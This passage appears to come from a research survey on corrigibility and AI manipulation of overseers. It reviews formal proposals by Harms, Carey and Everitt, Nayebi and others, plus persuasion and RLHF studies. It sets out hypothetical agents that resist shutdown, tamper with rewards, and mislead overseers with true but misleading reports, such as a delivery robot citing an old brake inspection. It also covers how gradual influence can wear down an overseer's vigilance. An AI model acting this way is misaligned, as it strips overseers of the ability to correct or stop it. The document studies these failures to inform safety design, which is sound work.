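That condition depends on separating values from plans. Harms explains the distinction in a comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. An agent may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs.

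The baseline problem applies fully to values. Suppose 30% of people would put the welfare of pigs above the price of pork if an agent stayed silent. An accurate account of pig farming raises this to 55%, and a series of cheerful advertisements lowers it to 25%. With sim = e^(−D), the similarity is about 0.87 for the accurate account and 0.99 for the advertisements. If neither affects people's power, their manipulation scores are 0.14 and 0.006, so the accurate account counts as over twenty times as manipulative as the advertisements.

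Harms acknowledges this and writes that the measure would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Harms and several commenters identified further problems with comparing people's values to what they would have been under inaction:

- The agent might try to undo changes that people welcome. If a conversation with the agent has led someone to new values, making them forget it would bring them closer to the baseline.
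- It can't protect people from manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed their values in the agent's absence, the baseline includes that change, and the agent may even have reason to bring it about itself.
- Over long periods, the baseline becomes strange. The owners of an AI system that did nothing would probably replace it with another one. If the replacement would have changed their values, the first system has reason to copy the change.

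Harms suggests comparing the agent's behaviour with pausing for a moment, instead of with never acting. An agent could then build its owner a refuge from propaganda, because pausing for a minute during the work would hardly change the owner's values.

However, a short baseline lets an agent reduce the penalty by dividing a large change into many small ones, because the divergence D grows roughly with the square of a small change. In the pig example, one conversation that moves people from 30% to 55% scores 0.14. If 25 conversations each move them by one percentage point, and each is compared with the moment before it, the scores add up to only about 0.005.

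### The mistake in the definition of power

Harms later found a more serious flaw, in the definition of power rather than the baseline. An agent that can tell what someone values, as well as what they ask for, can score highly by treating people terribly.

Suppose half of all diners rate pizza at 1 and cake at 0, the other half do the reverse, and all of them rate mud at −1. An obedient agent serves whatever the diner orders. A spiteful agent serves mud if the diner orders the food they really prefer, and otherwise serves the order.

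| | Diner acts on v | Diner acts on v′ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Spiteful agent | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For the spiteful agent, the first column is an average of 1 and −1. The diner's underlying taste, v′, differs from v half the time. The agent serves the order when they differ and mud when they match. In the second column, the order and the taste are both v′, so the diner always gets mud. The measure subtracts this column, so the agent gains by making it as bad as possible. Real diners usually order what they like, so this agent would usually serve them mud.

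Harms now recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. Dropping the subtracted term would remove this incentive, but Harms worries that an agent might then gather power for itself whenever a person's instructions were ambiguous. The original proposal included prominent warnings that it was certainly wrong in places and that training should favour well-chosen examples of good behaviour over the formula. Even so, Harms reports that none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the problem.

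### Measuring shifts in preferences

Micah Carroll and co-authors study the same question in recommender systems, which can increase engagement by changing what their users like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they trained some recommenders only for engagement and penalised others for shifting users' preferences. They then used simulated users to evaluate the recommendations by three standards: the preferences users had by that point, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have had after random recommendations.

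| Standard | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The version without a penalty was better by the preferences that the recommender had helped to form, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the other two standards. A second training method gave the same pattern. The penalty lowered the score on current preferences by about 30%, which seems a small loss if one trusts the other two standards.

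Whether to trust a recommender's influence on people's preferences depends on the baseline used for comparison. Random recommendations also influence people, and judging by initial preferences alone counts it as a loss when someone comes to like jazz. The experiment uses several baselines and rewards recommendations that do reasonably well by all of them. This is more robust than using a single baseline, but it works only when the baselines roughly agree.

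Carroll and co-authors generalised the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, drops the standard assumption in models of decision-making that a person's reward function is fixed. A parameter θ represents what the person currently values, which the AI system can influence. The same event can then be worth different amounts to the same person at different times, so R_θ(s, a, s′) need not equal R_θ′(s, a, s′), where the system takes action a in situation s and the result is s′.

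For example, a home assistant might offer to record everything its owner does. The owner dislikes the idea, so the recordings are worth −1 by the owner's present values, but after a month of persuasion the recordings would be worth +2. An assistant that maximises reward by the owner's later values will persuade them, while one that keeps to their initial values won't. Most people would probably prefer the second assistant. But the same numbers could describe a child who dreads swimming lessons and comes to love them, and in that case keeping to the initial values seems like a mistake. A rule based only on these rewards can't treat the two cases differently.

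Carroll and co-authors compare eight natural ways of defining what such a system should aim for. They find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques can systematically reward questionable influence when preferences change. They describe the trade-offs as seemingly inherent in choosing any objective, though their comparison doesn't prove that no better one exists.

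### Why a list of banned techniques is not enough

If no baseline is satisfactory, one might prohibit the methods that everyone recognises as manipulative instead of measuring effects. Armstrong agrees that many methods are clearly manipulative, including tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, and thinks an AI system could plausibly learn from examples to avoid them.

Armstrong objects that the list of banned methods may not constrain a sufficiently persuasive system. A system that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour-long conversation would never need a threat or a trick, so people could end up with the same beliefs despite the ban.

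The billionaire's valet would be nearly in this position if the billionaire planned to leave his money to charity instead. The billionaire has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good and asks the valet to educate him. The valet could stress administrative costs, tell moving stories about individuals, or emphasise health, animals or economic development. Each approach fits the billionaire's present values but would lead to a different will.

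Armstrong concludes that manipulation has to be judged by its outcome, by comparing what the person now believes or values with an idealised version of what they should believe or value. That requires working out the person's true values, or at least a range of acceptable ones. Armstrong then asks why a system that had done this shouldn't just pursue those values directly. The ban on manipulation was supposed to make AI systems safe before anyone had worked out how to specify human values. If Armstrong is right, a strong version of the ban requires solving that problem first.

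The argument depends on the system being extremely persuasive. A weaker system would sometimes need the banned methods, so banning them would prevent some harm. Armstrong accepts this and recommends partial measures, such as indifference methods and training for accurate answers, while people work out what they want from AI systems. Armstrong writes that, at best, these measures turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

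In a comment on Armstrong's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questions whether one must choose between methods and outcomes, since one can also ask what the system is trying to do. Christiano wouldn't want an AI to change his values without his knowledge, even through a pleasant conversation. He would ask it what it was trying to achieve. An honest system would admit to persuading him and stop when told to, while a dishonest one would have to lie, and keep lying to keep its story consistent as he asked more questions.

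Armstrong replies that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as best he could. Another commenter describes a system that honestly offers to discuss a moral question but gives some kinds of argument too much weight. Its user could ask any number of questions, get truthful answers and still end up convinced of something false. Christiano accepts that such errors are possible but considers them a separate problem from whether the system is trying to help in the way its user wants.

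### Do people have settled goals to protect?

Armstrong describes human values as underdefined, contradictory and manipulable, but still treats them as something an AI system could work out. Byrnes, in an essay published on 11 May 2026, doubts that there are always values to work out. If a person has no settled view on a question, there may be no fact about what they would have wanted without the agent's influence.

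Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken view of free will. If Ahmed presses a button because Bob lied about what it does, people attribute the action to Bob's will and call Ahmed manipulated. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they attribute the action to Ahmed's will, as though nothing had caused him to want it. But every desire has causes, such as an empty stomach, an upbringing or a conversation. The better an AI system can predict how people's desires respond to events, the less useful it is for the system to treat some desires as uncaused.

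People also tend to call influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. Asking someone afterwards whether they are glad to have been influenced doesn't settle whether they were manipulated, because a brainwashed person would be glad. Byrnes fears that an advanced system could follow the human example and shift people's norms step by step while classing everything it does as helpful advice.

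The essay reviews several possible solutions and finds none that would serve Byrnes's purpose, which is to give a future AI system a motivation that survives as the system becomes more capable. One changes the baseline to what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether the person would stay sane, and whether others would be happy with the person's conclusions. Byrnes also doesn't know how to train a system to care about something so abstract.

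A system could also be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that beliefs and desires are too entangled for a system to care about only one of them. A commenter suggests that the system could try to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without favoring any particular conclusion. The purchasing agent would then work hard to help its overseer understand the strange payment, but wouldn't care whether they asked for shutdown. This seems promising for shutdown requests, although somebody still has to decide which evidence the overseer should understand first.

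Another comment outlines a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, that avoids choosing a single baseline. The AI system would imagine the person's future selves after each action it could take, and would act only if those selves approved on the whole. An advertisement so persuasive that everyone who saw it wanted a world full of paperclips would fail this test, because the selves who hadn't seen it would object. But the result depends on how much weight each future gets. If an experience would shift a person's concern towards cats by 1 unit, and the futures with and without it count equally, their concern shifts by 0.5 units. Other weights give other results, so the proposal replaces the choice of a baseline with a choice of weights.

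Some commenters find Byrnes too pessimistic. One points out that deceiving people so that they serve someone else's preferences can be described without mentioning free will. Harms argues that much of the ordinary vocabulary is still usable, since we can say that a system controls for some result without assuming its goal is uncaused. Byrnes accepts that there may be precise concepts close to the everyday ones, but hasn't found one that separates counsel from manipulation when a person's goals change.

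That qualification matters for off switches. The overseer of a delivery robot with worn brakes doesn't know about the wear, but they don't want a crash, and no plausible amount of reflection would change that. Byrnes's argument is much stronger when an agent can change what its overseer regards as harm, as with the home assistant and its recordings.

### Could a rough idea of control be enough?

Christiano has suggested that an exact definition may not be necessary. On this view, people's vague sense of being informed and in control might be enough, even for systems far more capable than people, because most borderline cases would resolve on their own.

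In Christiano's example, a helper breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. The helper can tell the owner, clear up without mentioning it, make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and support the deception with elaborate lies. Suppose the owner would rate these 8, 5, 1 and 10. The weak attempt gets the lowest rating because the owner sees through it, and the elaborate one gets the highest because the owner never finds out.

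An agent can therefore earn good ratings by being open or by deceiving successfully, but few policies in between are rated well. The line between the two can be drawn almost anywhere in that gap, so the vagueness of "informed and in control" does little harm. The same pattern appears when an agent resists shutdown. A weak attempt earns a worse rating than obeying, but an overwhelming one leaves nobody able to rate the agent badly.

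The gap exists because, when things go slightly wrong, people notice, object and try to regain control. An agent that interferes a little therefore does worse than one that doesn't interfere at all. Christiano doesn't think this alone gives a reliable training method, and he doesn't claim that the two kinds of behaviour are always separate. An agent with many possible actions may find a path around the gap, perhaps by arguing philosophy with the owner until they no longer care about vases.

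The reply's main assumption is that people notice early errors. If an overseer has an independent 10% chance of detecting each small act of interference, they have an 88% chance of detecting at least one in twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the acts may all exploit the same blind spot. If one overseer in ten can see through that kind of trick and the others never can, the chance of detection is still 10% after twenty attempts. Some errors also give no sign until it is too late, as when the overseer of the robot with worn brakes sees nothing wrong until the robot crashes.

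Gradual influence can also change the standard by which people notice errors. Suppose an overseer at first asks for shutdown after 60% of serious incidents, and an agent lowers that rate by two percentage points a week. If the overseer notices only changes of at least five points within a week, they will never object, and after twenty weeks they will ask for shutdown only 20% of the time. Comparing their decisions with those of the first week would reveal a change of six points after three weeks. But the same comparison would also flag an overseer who had learned, from good evidence, that most of these incidents were harmless.

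## Can an agent be built, or proved, to keep its overseer vigilant?

A designer who can't define manipulation could require vigilance instead. Indifference methods only assume that the overseer is vigilant, but Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that restricts the agent to policies that keep the overseer vigilant.

### Vigilance as a constraint

The algorithm, called constrained optimisation (Algorithm 4), takes any task reward R and picks the policy that maximises E^π[R] subject to the constraints that the agent be obedient, be cautious and ensure vigilance with probability one. These constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability, so if at least one policy satisfies them, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy (Proposition 19, which has a one-line proof).

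Suppose the chatbot's reward is 1 if the conversation continues and 0 if it ends. Without constraints, the best policy is to continue the conversation regardless of what the user asks, which earns 1. Only three of the eight deterministic policies satisfy the constraints. Two of them always end the conversation and earn 0. The third, respect-obey, leaves the user alone and follows their request. The algorithm chooses it because it earns 1/2.

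Carey and Everitt mention a variant that requires only shutdown alignment. In the chatbot model, this variant would also allow manipulate-invert, which earns 1/2 as well, so the algorithm might return either policy.

### The circularity

To apply the constraints, a designer has to know how every policy would affect the overseer and how good each outcome would be for them. Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution value-laden because their definitions include U, the human's true utility. The definition of obedience doesn't include U, but it requires a definition of shutdown.

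Carey and Everitt themselves object that a designer who knew U could build an agent that maximises it, and would have little need for an off switch. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's utility function, but this algorithm takes the human's utility function as an input. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot forgets about crashes and values every trip at +1. An overseer who lets the robot out with worn brakes then counts as vigilant, so the constraint allows the robot to lie about its brakes every morning.

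They note that if U is known, the algorithm has one remaining use, since shutdown instructability could still help with non-obstruction. If a vigilant overseer's values change, an obedient agent continues to serve the overseer, while an agent built to maximise the old values might not.

The circularity is also less severe because vigilance depends only on whether continuing is worse than stopping. Suppose the brakes are worn on half of all mornings, a trip with sound brakes is worth +1, a trip with worn brakes is worth −x, and stopping is worth 0. Without further evidence, continuing is worth (1 − x)/2, which is negative for any x above 1. The designer needs to know that a trip with worn brakes does more harm than a trip with sound brakes does good, but not how much more.

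A designer who is unsure even of this could require a shutdown request whenever any plausible value of x would make one necessary. Unnecessary requests don't violate vigilance, but they do mean lost deliveries. This works only for harms the designer has thought of.

Another reason to use a range of values comes from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which argues that describing human preferences with a single precise utility model is unrealistic. If that is right, Algorithm 4 requires an input that may not exist.

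### Partial substitutes

Carey and Everitt's main reply to the circularity is that several existing methods aim at something close to vigilance or caution without full knowledge of U. They suggest four that may help with vigilance:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer. An adviser rewarded for winning has a reason to point out worn brakes, but it can't expose a fault it doesn't know about.
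- Designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. This would improve the overseer's evidence directly, if the trainers can recognise an incomplete explanation.
- Indifference methods could remove a reason to lie.
- Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies. They may be less useful against omissions, where there is no false statement to find.

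They suggest encouraging caution with penalties that favour small or reversible effects. One is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. If an agent has changed little, stopping it should leave people roughly where they started. But the penalty depends on what the designer measures. The accounting agent that scrambled a firm's records can still read them, so a measure of its own abilities might not detect the damage.

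Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because vigilance has to hold with probability one. This is a strict condition on how the overseer responds, but it doesn't require a method to detect every fault. Suppose a debate exposes a fraction d of the mornings with worn brakes, and the overseer always stops the robot when it does. If no fault comes up, continuing has a non-negative expected value as long as

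0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (1 − d) × 5 ≥ 0,

which holds when d is at least 0.8. A debate that misses one fault in five can therefore leave the overseer vigilant, provided that nothing else they see distinguishes the missed faults. An overseer who ignores an exposed fault once in a thousand times is not vigilant.

### Nayebi's no-go result

Nayebi objects that work like Carey and Everitt's has limited practical use because it assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead builds corrigibility from several separate terms, most of which don't refer to human welfare.

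The paper first argues that a single reward is not enough. It considers an agent that maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted, in environments with three features:

- The agent can shut down, after which it receives 0 forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, and then receives a constant amount more than twice as large as any normal reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

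Suppose normal rewards are at most 1 per step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's. Without tampering, the agent's total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If tampering gives a reward of 3 per step, the total is 30. The agent therefore tampers, and it avoids shutdown whenever it can get any positive reward by continuing to run. If passing through a catastrophic state leads to something valuable, the agent may also have reason to do that.

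Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all the corrigibility criteria in every environment of this kind. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi described the result as basically a formalisation of the paperclip maximiser argument. The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that tampering always yields more reward than anything the designer can offer.

### Five terms in order of priority

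In Nayebi's version of the off-switch game, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights below satisfy the theorem's conditions when the task term lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty, before weighting, is 0.5.

| Term | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 100 |
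| Switch access | Minus any change in the expected working of the off switch | 70 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a chosen set of measures | 50 |
| Task | How useful the outcome is for the task | 1 |

Theorem 1 states that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy waits for the overseer, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact. Only then does it pursue the task. The proof replaces each kind of bad behaviour with a good alternative and shows that the agent gains even in the least favourable case:

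- An agent that waits gets at least 100 − 60 − 50 − 10 = −20, even if it lies and has the largest possible impact. An agent that doesn't wait gets at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30.
- Among agents that wait, one that tells the truth gets at least 100 + 60 − 50 − 10 = 100. One that lies gets at most 100 − 60 + 10 = 50.
- Among truthful agents that wait, one with no impact gets at least 100 + 60 − 10 = 150. One with the smallest impact gets at most 100 + 60 − 25 + 10 = 145.

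The last comparison assumes that a true message with no measured impact is always available. None of the comparisons depends on how well the overseer chooses. The agent is rewarded simply for waiting, so it defers even when certain that the overseer is wrong. This avoids the main weakness of agents that defer only to learn what people want. The drawback is that a self-driving car built this way would wait for approval even if its overseer were a toddler.

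The five terms still add up to a single number, which the no-go result seems to rule out. In the workshop version published in February 2026, Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a strict order of priority. It also matters that the one-round game has no option to tamper with rewards. In the 2026 version, the low-impact term also penalises the agent for changing its own terms and weights. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also solves a version of the shutdown problem by ranking utilities in strict priority.

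### A true report that misleads

The truthfulness term applies to each sentence the agent says, not to what the overseer concludes from it. Suppose the delivery robot uses the five weights above. Its task term is 10 if it goes out and 2 if it stays in. Its brakes are equally likely to be worn or sound. For the overseer, a trip is worth −5 with worn brakes and +1 with sound ones, and staying in is worth 0. The overseer lets the robot go if its report sounds reassuring, and stops it if the robot reports wear or says nothing. None of the reports affects the switch or the low-impact measures.

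| What the robot reports each morning | Robot's average score | Overseer's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| "My brakes are sound" | 110 | −2 |
| "My brakes passed an inspection in March" | 170 | −2 |
| Today's sensor reading | 166 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 162 | 0 |

The truthfulness term rules out the lie, because the robot loses 120 points when it lies on mornings with worn brakes. The term still allows the inspection report, which is true every morning and earns the highest score. The robot then waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and says nothing false, but its overseer is not vigilant, because they approve a trip worth −2 on average given their evidence.

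Nayebi's proof that a vigilant overseer benefits relies on Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6, but it measures both vigilance and benefit by the task term. By this term, a trip is worth 10 and staying in is worth 2, so the robot's overseer counts as vigilant and the benefit is 10. The theorem is correct, but in this example it establishes a benefit only in terms of deliveries.

If the task term were the overseer's own utility, the robot would score 160.5 for the sensor reading, 160 for saying nothing and 158 for the inspection report, so it would choose to inform the overseer. This construction can therefore give the agent a reason to support vigilance, but only if the designer uses the overseer's utility as the task term, an input Nayebi wanted to avoid.

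Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that "even a truthful message can omit crucial information", and uses the low-impact term to prevent irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved. This doesn't help here, because the misled overseer approves the trip.

The 2026 version makes the stronger claim that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This could work if one of the chosen measures covered crashes, because the robot would then lose points for a message that led to a dangerous trip. But someone would have to include that measure in advance.

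Nayebi's two measures are whether shutdown remains reachable and whether the agent's values are unchanged. The first can be read in two ways. Its formula concerns whether someone could switch the agent off, which no report about brakes affects. According to the accompanying explanation, however, the agent loses points for any increase or decrease in the probability of a press. On that reading, an honest warning can lose the agent points. If an overseer would let the robot go unless warned, a warning about worn brakes raises the probability of a press from 0 to 1. With two measures, that is an average change of 0.5 and a penalty of 25 points, which is more than the task term can ever offset. The robot would keep quiet, because the penalty is measured against the agent's inaction.

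An agent's honesty, even if complete, doesn't make its overseer vigilant. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A fully corrigible agent waits, gets approval and takes the harmful action, whereas a shutdown-aligned agent would have stopped. The deference term also keeps the corrigible agent from switching itself off to make up for the overseer's carelessness, since it would lose 200 points by doing so under the example weights.

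### Learned terms and repeated decisions

In practice, designers would have to train a model to estimate the five terms. Nayebi shows that, in one round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a measured impact is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, ε_model is the largest error in the estimated total score, and C depends on the weight gaps.

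For the example weights, C is 0.32, so keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires an ε_model of less than 0.008 on a score that can reach 170, even if the agent plans perfectly. Larger weights would widen the gaps, but they would also magnify errors in the terms they multiply. The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. An estimator that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual situations would not meet the theorem's condition.

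Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the same five terms. Its conditions are much harder to meet, because the immediate advantage of good behaviour has to exceed anything the agent could gain later by behaving badly now. Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, or below a lower limit if small impacts are possible, and suggests capping rewards when γ is larger.

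The ordering of the weights implies a stricter limit on γ. The advantage of having no impact is at most the fourth weight, α₄. The theorem limits what the agent could gain later by bounding the size of the score in any round by α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task term. Given the required gaps between the weights, this bound is more than 4.5α₄. The theorem requires the advantage to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the bound, which is possible only if γ is below 1/10. The next round would then count for less than a tenth of the present one, so the agent would hardly plan ahead. Capping the score would lower the bound, but it would also reduce the immediate advantage.

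The guarantee of human benefit over many rounds also requires every safe round to have an expected task value of at least B, the maximum. A delivery robot that sometimes stays in would not meet this condition, so the theorem gives no useful assurance about it.

### What an audit can prove

An attacker might overwrite the values of even a well-designed agent. Nayebi asks whether an inspector, given a full description of the modified agent and its environment, could determine if the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every agent and environment.

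The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Given any program P, one can construct an agent that runs P, does nothing else until P stops, and then disables its off switch. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P stops. An inspector who could always determine whether an agent violates corrigibility could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

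For example, P might search for a counterexample to an unproven conjecture about whole numbers. Certifying the agent as safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

The result rules out a universal test, but not a proof about a particular agent. For example, an inspector can certify an agent whose program contains no way of touching the switch. The result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but there are far too many states to check in practice.

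Nayebi extends the result to inspectors who use methods such as debate between AI systems, and concludes that none of these methods can certify safety over an unlimited future. Debate might still substitute for vigilance, because that only requires helping an overseer with the current decision.

The question becomes manageable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and proposes repeated audits. In each audit, the inspector simulates the agent many times for that number of steps and counts violations, with random noise added to protect users' data. The audit reveals only whether the agent passed.

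The test in the proof is less strict than the definition of safety it is supposed to check. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if it has no chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps, but the inspector declares an agent safe if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that disables its switch in one run in ten would usually pass.

More runs and a lower threshold would help. Without the noise, 3,000 runs with no violation would give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a thousand, but no number of random runs can establish that it is zero. If the number of possible runs is finite, an inspector could check them all, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

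These limits concern checking a property that somebody has already stated. An inspector can easily recognise in the record of a run when the agent disables a switch, and can count how often it happens. For vigilance, the inspector first needs to know what counts as a lapse. The record of a delivery might show that the robot reported its March inspection, the overseer approved the trip and the robot came back safely. Whether the overseer lapsed depends on how often the brakes are worn on mornings with the same report, and on how bad a crash would be for the overseer. More simulations can show how often the brakes are worn, but not how bad a crash would be.

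## How vigilant are real overseers, and how obedient are present systems?

Nobody has measured vigilance as Carey and Everitt define it, because an experimenter would have to know how good each outcome is for the participant. As substitutes, experimenters set tasks with a known right answer, decide in advance which options count as harmful, or record how far people's opinions move. Obedience is easier to test, because an experimenter can ask the system to stop and see what it does.

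### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional difficulties. Each scenario had four options, and the researchers had in advance judged one best and three harmful, such as buying a product that didn't exist. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and then rated them again. One assistant tried to help them. A second had the hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

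The table gives the share of cases in which participants switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(These are the figures in the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial ones.)

The trial is relevant to vigilance because switching to a harmful option resembles letting a harmful run continue. But the percentages don't measure how often overseers lapse, because participants were not deciding whether to shut the assistant down, and the researchers used their own view of harm as a proxy for each person's utility. The figures also leave out anyone who preferred a harmful option from the start.

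Participants often switched to a harmful option even with the neutral assistant, so part of the error was not due to manipulation. Giving the assistant a hidden aim roughly doubled the rate of harmful switches for financial decisions and more than tripled it for emotional ones. Giving it the tactics as well made no measurable difference, so withholding them would not have protected participants.

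Of the participants who discussed money with the second assistant, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more participants may have been suspicious. Still, an overseer's satisfaction with an agent seems to be poor evidence that the overseer is vigilant.

### Does more manipulation change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either chatted with the model or read information cards. The model and the cards both favoured one side. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

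The model had a covert goal in every chat. Its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in one condition and, in the other, not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of the responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

Despite this difference, the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. The chats were more effective than the cards for both policy and investments. For supplements the results were mixed, and the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on outsiders with more. So a designer can't estimate how much an agent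 has influenced its overseer by counting manipulative phrases in a transcript.

These experiments give only indirect evidence about vigilance, because they measure whether people changed their views, not whether the new views were worse. Someone who moves money into a riskier fund after hearing good arguments counts the same as someone the model misled. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a rate measured with one group of overseers may not hold for another.

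### AI systems against expert persuaders

If an agent argues that it should keep running, an organisation might ask a human expert to argue the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

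In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with bonuses for success. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

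Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at detecting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

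The advantage also held when people were donating real money. Professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised about 7p more per person and Claude raised about 21p more.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for an overseer than for a voter, because an agent trying to avoid shutdown has to persuade its overseer only until the decision is made.

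Like the experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, these concern a precondition of vigilance. They show that an AI system can change a person's decision, but not whether the person's original view was right. No participant heard both sides, so the experiments also don't show how an overseer would respond if an agent and an expert disagreed. The result on speed suggests limiting how much an agent may write to its overseer, though this safeguard would also restrict honest warnings.

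### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

An agent might mislead its overseer without being told to if its training rewards it for gaining approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, which are small and old by present standards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

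In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people approved a wrong answer.

| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
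| Questions, reward model specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

For the programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. Training hardly improved the models' actual correctness on either task. Approving a wrong answer is a fairly close proxy for a lapse of vigilance, since the overseer lets through something they should have stopped. But this measure counts every error equally, and an evaluator may have judged reasonably from what they managed to read in three minutes.

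Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they acknowledge that their evidence is "not comprehensive".

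It is therefore unclear whether ordinary training on human approval makes people worse overseers. The critique applies less to the evaluators' performance before this training, when they already approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about the passages. A short time limit may be enough to make an overseer unreliable, even if the agent has not learned to mislead them.

### Mathematics problems and a shutdown script

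Experiments on obedience can follow the definition more closely, because an experimenter can carry out the intervention do(H=0).

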